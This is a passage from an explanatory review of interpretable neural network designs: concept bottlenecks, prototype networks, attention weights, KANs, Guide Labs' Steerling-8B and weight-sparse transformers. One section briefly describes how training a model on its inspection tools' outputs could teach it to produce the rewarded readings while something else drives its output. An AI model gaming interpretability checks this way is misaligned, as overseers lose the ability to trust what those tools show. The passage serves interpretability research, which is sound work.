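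That would stop the leak but can't supply the missing information. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors read off a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model leaks, its score for "grade" may include hidden information about the spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade may erase that information. If it doesn't leak, it recommends treatment without considering the spread.

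*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) concludes from cases like this that some leakage is worth having, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and people won't use a model that is much less accurate. It proposes letting the extra information through but training the model on examples in which somebody has already set all the concepts to their true values. The model then has to adjust its answer properly when someone corrects a concept, and it uses the extra information for what the concepts don't cover.

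With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a leak-free model identified 48% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed units and the new training loss identified 73%. It predicted the concepts about as well as the leak-free model, and it improved when people corrected those predictions. For a typical species, about four of the five units it weighted most heavily were concepts that the leak-free model also relied on most, compared with only two without the new loss.

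This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, and it refutes the stronger claim that leakage always ruins interventions. It is much weaker evidence that people understand the model. The extra 25 percentage points come from information that nobody has named, and 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the result a partial explanation, which seems fair, and sets aside the worry that the unnamed part may exploit accidental patterns in the data, arguing that every neural network has this problem. A partial explanation may be enough for a doctor who wants a second opinion, but someone trying to rule out a dangerous reason for a decision would need to examine the unnamed part.

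### This looks like that

Prototype networks don't need anyone to name concepts. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, or prototypes. An ordinary image network first turns each region of the photograph into a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, and during training the method replaces it with the list for an actual patch of a training image, so people can see where it came from. The network then measures the distance d between each region and each prototype and converts it into a similarity:

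similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each prototype keeps its best match in the image, and a weighted sum of these matches gives a score for every species. The explanation shows the pairs: this part of the photograph looks like that part of a training image, so the bird is probably the same species. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy within a few percentage points of comparable networks without prototypes.

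The phrase "looks like" is the weak point, because the network compares lists of numbers while the people reading the explanation compare pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the two comparisons can give different results. They altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, and made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly. Ordinary JPEG compression could also change the similarities a great deal while leaving the photograph looking much the same.

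Even when a match looks sensible, people can misread what the network is matching. If a prototype shows a red, striped wing, the network might be matching the red, the stripes or the outline, and people can't tell which from the picture. In *This Looks Like That, Because...*, Nauta and colleagues (2021) proposed changing the hue, contrast, texture or shape of a patch, one at a time, and measuring how far the similarity drops. The prototype could then have a caption saying that hue matters a lot and shape hardly at all. This is useful, but it means that prototypes, which were supposed to explain the network's decisions, need a post-hoc explanation themselves.

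Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested how well such explanations help people in *HIVE*, a study with nearly a thousand participants. It covered four methods of explaining image classifiers, including ProtoPNet and a related design that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Participants' ratings of how similar the matched patches looked often disagreed with the network's. Participants also tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations didn't help them much in telling right predictions from wrong ones. Such explanations can be worse than none, because someone without one might have been more careful.

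### Is attention an explanation?

Nobody designed attention mainly as an explanation, but people began to read it as one. In a network that classifies text, an attention layer gives each word i a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the words' internal vectors hᵢ:

output = Σ αᵢhᵢ

If the network calls a film review negative and "dreadful" has a weight of 0.9, it is natural to say that "dreadful" was the reason.

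Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words mattered to a prediction, using small networks that read text in sequence. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. They usually agreed only weakly. If the weights were the reason for the prediction, changing them should also change the prediction. But shuffling them often made little difference, and Jain and Wallace could usually find a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction.

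One likely reason is that hᵢ doesn't represent the word alone, because the network has mixed information from the whole sentence into every position before it applies attention. Suppose the vector for "dreadful" is the number 2.0 and the vector for "the", which now reflects the tone of its neighbours, is 1.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 1.99. Swapping the weights gives 1.91, which probably leads to the same verdict, although the explanation now identifies "the" as the more important word.

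Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other weights that would have worked doesn't show that the learned ones are arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the network alone, but a real network learns them together. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. They then used the attention weights from the original and new networks in a simpler model that processes every word separately. The original weights helped this model more, so they did contain information about which words matter. On some of the datasets, though, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so there was nothing for attention to explain.

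The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that whether attention explains anything depends on the task and on what counts as an explanation, and that people can test it in each case. They didn't show that a high weight is the reason for a prediction. Attention weights can sometimes give a plausible account of a prediction, but people can't assume that the account is faithful to how the model made it.

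### Curves instead of weights

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, are a later design with a different promise. An ordinary network multiplies a value by a number on each connection and then applies a fixed function at each unit. In a KAN every connection has its own learned curve, and the units only add. People can plot each curve and look at it, and sometimes replace it with a formula. For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers using nothing but sums and squares, because

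xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in *KAN* and claimed that these networks could be both more accurate and more interpretable than ordinary ones. They based this claim mostly on small mathematical and scientific problems.

KANs did less well in fairer comparisons. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared them with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and audio, and KANs stayed ahead only at representing formulas. That advantage seemed to come from the shape of their curves, since ordinary networks with similar curves caught up. Gao and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues (2025), who found that KANs often train unstably and fall behind ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows.

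KANs are readable when they represent a formula with a few variables. In a deeper KAN, the input to a curve is a sum of other curves' outputs, and a reader can't tell from a clear plot of the curve what that sum represents. Even in the multiplication example, a reader sees two squares and has to work out that together they make a product.

### What a label doesn't fix

The parts of a KAN have no names, but the other three designs give people concept scores, prototype similarities or attention weights to read. These all lie on the critical path, as Gao and colleagues require of an intrinsic design. But the labels can be misleading. Training makes a unit called "fur" agree with fur in the labelled examples, and it makes a prototype's numbers match those of one real image patch, but neither constraint limits what else the part may respond to. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation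 Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a concept called "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps the model predict that somebody is male.

Giving part of a network a human label does not guarantee that the part encodes what the label describes. People can reduce this mismatch by rounding scores, adding noise or training on corrected concepts. They can look for any remaining mismatch by changing a part and checking that the output changes as the part's label implies. Such tests are feasible for 112 bird attributes with known true values. They are much harder for a system like Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, because many abstract concepts have no list of true values to test against.

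## Can a language model's outputs be built from named concepts?

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to text of every kind. Guide Labs trained the model and released it in February 2026. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company promised that people can trace every token the model generates (a token is a word or part of one) to the prompt, to concepts they understand and to the training data. In August, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* how they built and tested the model. They work at Guide Labs, so they are reporting results for their own company's product.

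### A library of 33,732 concepts

Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for all the text a language model learns from, so Madsen and colleagues built one, mostly using another language model, Mistral Small. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had Mistral tag each chunk with words and phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident", and discarded the incoherent groups. They then had Mistral name the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Finally, they trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

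Nearly all the concepts describe subject matter. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 are categories the researchers considered relevant to AI alignment. The library therefore has very few concepts that someone could use to watch for dangerous behaviour.

A language model can confidently name a meaningless group, so the researchers tested the names on people. They showed participants only the words most typical of the chunks that carried a concept. Participants saw a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts. This is decent evidence that the names suit the text they came from, but it doesn't show whether a part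 of the trained model responds to what its name says.

### Adding up a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the blank it can fill most confidently. Most of the model is an ordinary transformer, the layered network behind most current language models. For each position in the text, 32 layers compute a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Normally, an output layer turns h directly into a score, called a logit, for every possible token. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to choose it.

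Madsen and colleagues put a concept module between the last of these layers and the output layer. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the concept is present, and a direction, which is a learned list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives k̂. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which emerge during training and have no names in the library. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

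Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y)

Here W(y) is the output layer's own list of numbers for y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the model is filling the blank in "She went to the bank to ask about a ___". The named concept "personal finance" has the direction (2, 0) and an activation of 0.8, so k̂ = (1.6, 0). One unknown concept has the direction (0.4, 1.4) and an activation of 0.5, so û = (0.2, 0.7). The residual must then be (0.2, 0.3). If W for "loan" is (1, 2), the logit of "loan" is

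1.6 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 4

"Personal finance" contributes 1.6 of the logit's total of 4. Setting its activation to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit to exactly 2.4.

The equation would be exact with any concept. If we replaced "personal finance" with "volcanoes" and gave it an arbitrary direction of (0, 1) and an activation of 0.5, k̂ would be (0, 0.5) and the residual would be (1.8, −0.2). The logit of "loan" would still be 1 + 1.6 + 1.4 = 4, and the display would attribute a quarter of it to "volcanoes". Removing "volcanoes" would lower the logit by exactly 1, as the display implies. The residual always makes up the difference, so the sum equals the original hidden state, as Madsen and colleagues note. One could split the hidden state of any ordinary language model this way. If the split means more in Steerling-8B, that is because of how Guide Labs trained the model.

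The researchers define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions, which together require more than exact arithmetic. The quantities in an explanation must be part of the computation, the explanation must predict what happens when somebody changes them, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of change. People must also find the descriptions of the quantities accurate, and the quantities must together account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction. The volcano example meets the first two conditions through algebra alone. A unit named "sports" that also carries information about gender could meet the first three but would fail the fourth.

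### Four losses

Training combines four losses. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which penalises the model for filling in blanks wrongly.

The second, the concept loss, teaches the module to detect the named concepts. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the module computes the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

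where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at successive tokens. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability for the chunk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The loss is small if the chunk has the label and large if it doesn't.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever the correct named concepts leave unexplained in h, which pushes the residual towards zero. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unknown parts so that they don't store the same information. Training also randomly drops out the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

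During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown concepts and don't stop a named concept from carrying information beyond its name. This problem, called leakage, also affects smaller concept bottlenecks. To limit it, training gives the output layer the true labels instead of the module's own activations, all the time at first and about half the time later. In a trial where the share of true labels fell to zero early, the concepts' directions matched their names much less closely.

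The share does fall to zero during mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens. By then the output layer is learning from the decimal values the module itself produces, much as the output layers of the jointly trained bird and knee models did. Guide Labs tracks interpretability with four measures, none of which tests directly for leakage.

### Does the cost grow with size?

If the module held a model back more and more as the model grew, nobody would use it in a highly capable system. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, claimed that interpretability was instead a "fixed tax", meaning a small constant cost. Madsen and colleagues tested this with four families of models: ordinary ones that write from left to right, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. The sizes ran from about 10 million to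 5 billion parameters. For each family they fitted a power law relating the lowest achievable loss L to the training compute C:

L = a × C^α

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster.

| Family | α | Loss after ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 87% of the earlier loss |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 85% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 89% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 85% |

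Madsen and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the models with concepts gain more from extra compute. The library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million size but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The library is far too big for the smallest models, which raises their losses and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. This mismatch also makes it harder to rule out a penalty that grows slowly with size, because the quickly shrinking overhead could hide it.

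Madsen and colleagues describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the fitted models differ by a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Still, a fit to the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss reasonably well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72.

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models from other developers. A comparison with a model trained on the same data without the module would directly measure how much the module lowers performance. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, while the other models ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. The other models used 2 to 16 times more compute, and the researchers describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of them on average.

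The gap widened after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% over six benchmarks, while three of the five models in that comparison scored between 51% and 56%. The module may account for little of the gap. The pretraining data contained little mathematics or code, and a schedule that blanked out too much of the text probably damaged the model's general knowledge.

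### Do larger models become easier to read?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the bolder claim that models trained this way become more interpretable as they grow. The evidence is that four measures improved with compute in both model families that had the module: how accurately the module detects named concepts, how little the named and unknown parts overlap, how much of each prediction runs through the module, and how well the concepts' directions match their names. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more training data mainly improved the match between directions and names.

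In Steerling-8B itself, the match with names peaked in the first third of pretraining and then slipped. The overlap between named and unknown parts rose sharply in the last third, fell during mid-training, and was worst after instruction tuning. Guide Labs reports that the overlap in the mid-trained model was lower than predicted, at 1.55 against 2.16, but that prediction came from a formula based on compute alone. The more detailed formula, which separates model size from data and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62, less than half the actual overlap.

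Even without these problems, the measures would show only that the module works better in larger models. A larger transformer also does more computation before the module receives any input, and none of the four measures covers that computation.

### How much do the named concepts carry?

The measure most relevant to the promise of explaining every token is called concept contribution. It is the module's share of a logit, ignoring plus and minus signs:

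(|k̂·W(y)| + |û·W(y)|) / (|k̂·W(y)| + |û·W(y)| + |ε·W(y)|)

In the "loan" example this is 3.2 / 4, or 80%, although the only named concept supplies 40%. Steerling-8B scored 88% after mid-training and 89% after instruction tuning, and Guide Labs gave a figure of over 84% in February. These figures count the unknown concepts as explained, so they don't establish a minimum share for the named ones.

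Unknown concepts seem to account for a large share of the model's output. Each prediction in the mid-trained model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unknown ones. In a trial with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, compressing only the unknown concepts' directions lowered the contribution score from about 90% to 80%. The reconstruction loss also trains the unknown concepts to capture whatever the named ones miss, so the score could be high even if the named concepts did almost nothing.

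The score also ignores signs, so it can be high even when the two concept parts cancel out. If the named part adds 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the score is 10/11, or 91%, but the whole logit equals the residual.

The residual seems to matter less in the finished model than it did during training. Guide Labs reports that removing it from Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, it did much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. They kept the residual. The drop in performance is hard to reconcile with the results of Ismail and colleagues, who described a design with no residual and reported accuracy almost equal to that of ordinary models.

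Removing both the unknown concepts and the residual would be a more informative test than removing the residual alone. If the model still wrote good text using only the named concepts, that would be much stronger evidence that people can understand its predictions through those concepts.

### Are the concepts causes or decoration?

A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concept loss looks like "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tools that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way can learn to produce the readings that training rewards without changing how it works. Here, the concept units might activate at the right moments because the loss rewards it, while something else determines the text.

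One of the four measures tests whether a concept's effect on the output fits its name. Each concept's direction raises the logits of some tokens more than others, and a judge model, Mistral Small, rated how well the most-raised tokens fitted the concept's name. Mistral Small had also named the concepts. The average rating at the end of pretraining was 3.73 out of 5, where 3 means a partial fit and 4 a good fit with some noise. The concept loss doesn't train this match directly, and the raised logits are the concept's actual effect on the output. An active concept therefore tends to push the output towards words that suit its name, though the push may be small compared with everything else that affects the output.

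The researchers also tested steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the model's hidden states while it writes. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, the judge rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read.

| Condition | Concept appears | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 |
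| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the matching unit in the module stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. That is a poor result after 1.2 trillion tokens of training, and Madsen and colleagues say that the model did not steer reliably at this stage. They say this is because no directions were added during training.

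To fix this, they added such directions during mid-training, with one loss for failing to activate the matching unit and another for failing to favour words typical of the concept. This makes the model more useful to someone who wants to control it, but the test is now weaker evidence because the model has been trained to produce the response the test measures.

Steering shows what happens when people add a concept, but the objection is about text that nobody has steered. Ismail and colleagues show a few examples in which suppressing a concept removed unwanted content, but the method in the August report directly lowers the logits of words that match the concept, whether or not the concept was active. It would remove those words even if the concept had played no part in producing them. A better test would be to take ordinary outputs, remove only the contributions of the concepts with the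 highest displayed scores, and compare the effect with that of removing unnamed parts of the same size.

### Other things to build from

Other language models use different building blocks. The concept-bottleneck language models of Sun and colleagues (2025) use lists of concepts that ChatGPT drew up for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. People can check such a short list much more thoroughly than a library of 33,732 entries, but the list couldn't describe general text. Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, attach "sense vectors" to each token instead of using named concepts. They don't need a library, but people have to work out what each vector means.

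PRISM, by Ley and colleagues (2026), forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A reader can look at the examples but has to guess which shared property matters, as with the prototype networks that classify birds. According to Madsen and colleagues, Backpack models and PRISM have been tried only at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B.

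### The 32 layers before the module

The module receives the hidden state only after the transformer has finished computing it, so the display can show that "personal finance" was active but not how the layers led to that activation.

Guide Labs offers a way to trace an output back to the prompt by measuring how sensitive the output is to each prompt token. The method replaces a token with a blank, gradually changes the blank into the real token, and adds up the effect on the logit. The blank is a suitable starting point because diffusion training has taught the model to treat it as missing information. The mixtures in between are less reliable, since training uses only blanks and real tokens. Even a perfect score would identify which words mattered without showing what the layers did with them.

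The link between an output and the training data is weaker still. The February announcement refers to the training data that "drove the output", but the system searches for the chunks most similar to the output, and Madsen and colleagues say they are not claiming that those chunks had a causal influence on it. Their definition covers particular questions about an output, and they do not claim that people can understand every neuron or the entire model.

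How much this limits the explanation depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 6 and the model answers 102. A concept such as "multiplication" can explain why the answer is a number, but it would probably raise the logit of 112 about as much as that of 102. The higher logit for 102 must come from finer differences in the hidden state, which the 32 layers have already computed before the module identifies any concepts.

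## Can a network's internal wiring be made simple enough to read?

Steerling-8B still computes its concepts with ordinary transformer layers. Other researchers have tried to make such layers readable by changing how their neurons respond or by removing most of their connections. They hope that a network with simpler wiring will develop parts that people can identify afterwards, even though no one assigned meanings to those parts in advance.

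### Neurons that compete

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that a transformer applies to the neurons in each layer. The usual function treats every neuron separately. The replacement, called SoLU, makes them compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of neuron values, and softmax turns it into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest values taking most of the total. A list with one strongly active neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out almost unchanged, while each value in an evenly spread list, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favours giving a feature its own neuron and penalises superposition, which spreads features over shared neurons.

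With this change alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered almost all of the loss by adding a normalisation step, which rescales each layer's output to a standard size. Members of the team then judged neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They had a minute or two to find one description that fitted at least 80% of a neuron's strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they managed this for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%.

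The normalisation step probably restored superposition as well as performance. When SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, normalisation can make it large again. One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", by sorting about a thousand examples of text that activated it. Unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation, especially among weak activations. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits this explanation. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that it might hide some features and lead people to believe wrongly that they had understood them all. They later became more pessimistic about their main test because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations.

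Readable neurons wouldn't be enough, because the connections between them can be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers took a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and multiplied out its matrices to get the direct effects of its tokens, positions and features on one another and on the output. This gave about 331 million weights. The largest one leading directly from the token "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such weights are a by-product of fitting many connections into a small space, and other parts of the model normally outweigh them. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, but the model still had more helpful weights left than it had parameters.

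### Training with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers whose neurons each have only a few connections, using Python code as the training data. A transformer's layers pass information through a list of numbers at each position in the text. Each entry in the list is called a channel, and in an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every neuron is connected to every channel.

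They did this by keeping only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix after every training update and setting the rest to zero. They started with all the connections and usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. The zeroed weights still received updates, so a connection could return if it became useful. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels.

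To test whether this made the models simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, since the next symbols should be ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

For each task, they used a procedure called pruning to search for the smallest circuit that could do the job. They gave an on/off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel and every point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. An optimiser then adjusted the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the task loss low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability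 of about 86% for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary Python code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. They also switched off the nodes in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact, and the model then did badly at the task.

### Twelve nodes that close a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It starts with two neurons in the first layer. One detects opening quotation marks and is positive for either a single or a double mark. The other tells the two apart and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

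Ten layers later, an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) uses the outputs of both neurons. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, then averages the tokens' "values" using those weights. Here the quote detector provides the key, the classifier provides the value, and the query is nearly constant.

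Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the query and key give a score of 5 for the opening quote and 0 for each of ten other tokens. The opening quote then gets a weight of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) = 0.94

If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative output makes a closing single mark more likely.

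This is about as clear as an explanation of a trained network gets, because a person can follow every step from input to output. But it explains only one task, and the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

### Predicting a mistake

A good explanation should also predict what the model will do in situations that researchers didn't use to find the explanation. Gao and colleagues tested this with a circuit that determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. Python lists can contain other lists, so the correct number depends on how deeply nested the current position is.

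One attention head in the circuit detects opening brackets and gives every token the same weight, so its output is the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets, not a count of them. A second head compares this fraction with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the fraction is above it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and there are ten tokens so far. A flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.1, which predicts that the model will mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model made this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

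These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because they are about how the whole model behaves on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method. Still, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Their bracket diagram also leaves out some of the parts involved. They thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without already knowing which task to look for, and anyone searching a model for behaviour they haven't thought of lacks that knowledge.

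### Why nobody can simply build a large one

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the most capable models.

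Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed makes it easier to read but less capable, whereas making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability. But Gao and colleagues have so far had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were again spread over several nodes that also did other work. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

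Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to make the method useful despite the computing power it needs. One is to build a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model that covers only an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking, alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In an early trial, they changed the quote-type channel in a sparse model and translated the change into a small dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar trial with a different task had a weaker effect.

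### Does pruning find what the model was doing?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving names and pronouns, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on a third task, predicting question marks. The circuits also looked readable, but some of them didn't match what the original models were doing.

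One test compared an ordinary task with a nonsense one. In the ordinary task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and pruning found circuits of about 10 nodes for it. In the nonsense task, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A language model would not normally learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time.

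Pruning can create behaviour because removing a node changes the computation. Suppose one node raises the score of "when" by 3 after a woman's name, and another lowers it by 3. They cancel out in the complete model, but if pruning removes the second node, the first appears to be part of a circuit for writing "when". With thousands of nodes to choose from, an optimiser has many chances to find combinations like this.

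In a second test, the researcher examined how the circuits generalised. The sentences mentioned two people, and the correct pronoun was always the one that matched the first. During pruning the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it almost no probability, so using one of them to predict the model's answer would have led to a confident but wrong prediction.

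The normalisation step that complicated SoLU may contribute here too. A pruned model's internal values are smaller, so the last normalisation scales them up more, and a few nodes can have a much larger effect than before pruning. When the researcher froze the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so the scaling can't be the whole explanation.

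One important difference from OpenAI's work is that the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values. This usually gave smaller circuits, though the replication's author later thought that averages might have been more faithful. But Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, in which changing an irrelevant node to any value it takes in ordinary text should not affect the result. The replication's author blames the pruning method and says that the results reveal little about whether sparse training is a good idea. That seems right, but the results do weaken the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller, since pruning produced that figure. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because the circuit predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

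### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by studying single weights. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large amount of text, and record where its predictions change. They then use a language model to propose up to 100 short descriptions of those places, each written as a small Python function. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model affects predictions when the current word is "import" or "from".

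They test each description by putting the weight back only where the description applies:

recovery = (L₋ − L_f) / (L₋ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₋ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only in the described places. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 0.9, so the description covers 90% of the weight's effect. They then restore the weight only in all the other places, which should recover very little. A description passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

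Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this on four small models, two of them from the February replication. They scored the descriptions on text not used to produce them, first on one sample and then, in a stricter test, on ten.

| Model | Weights passing on one new sample | Weights passing reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
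| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the share for sparse models at 12 to 31%, which matches neither column. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17 to 35%, as in the first column. The percentages can also differ by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions. The order of the four models stayed the same in every variation, so the difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any single percentage.

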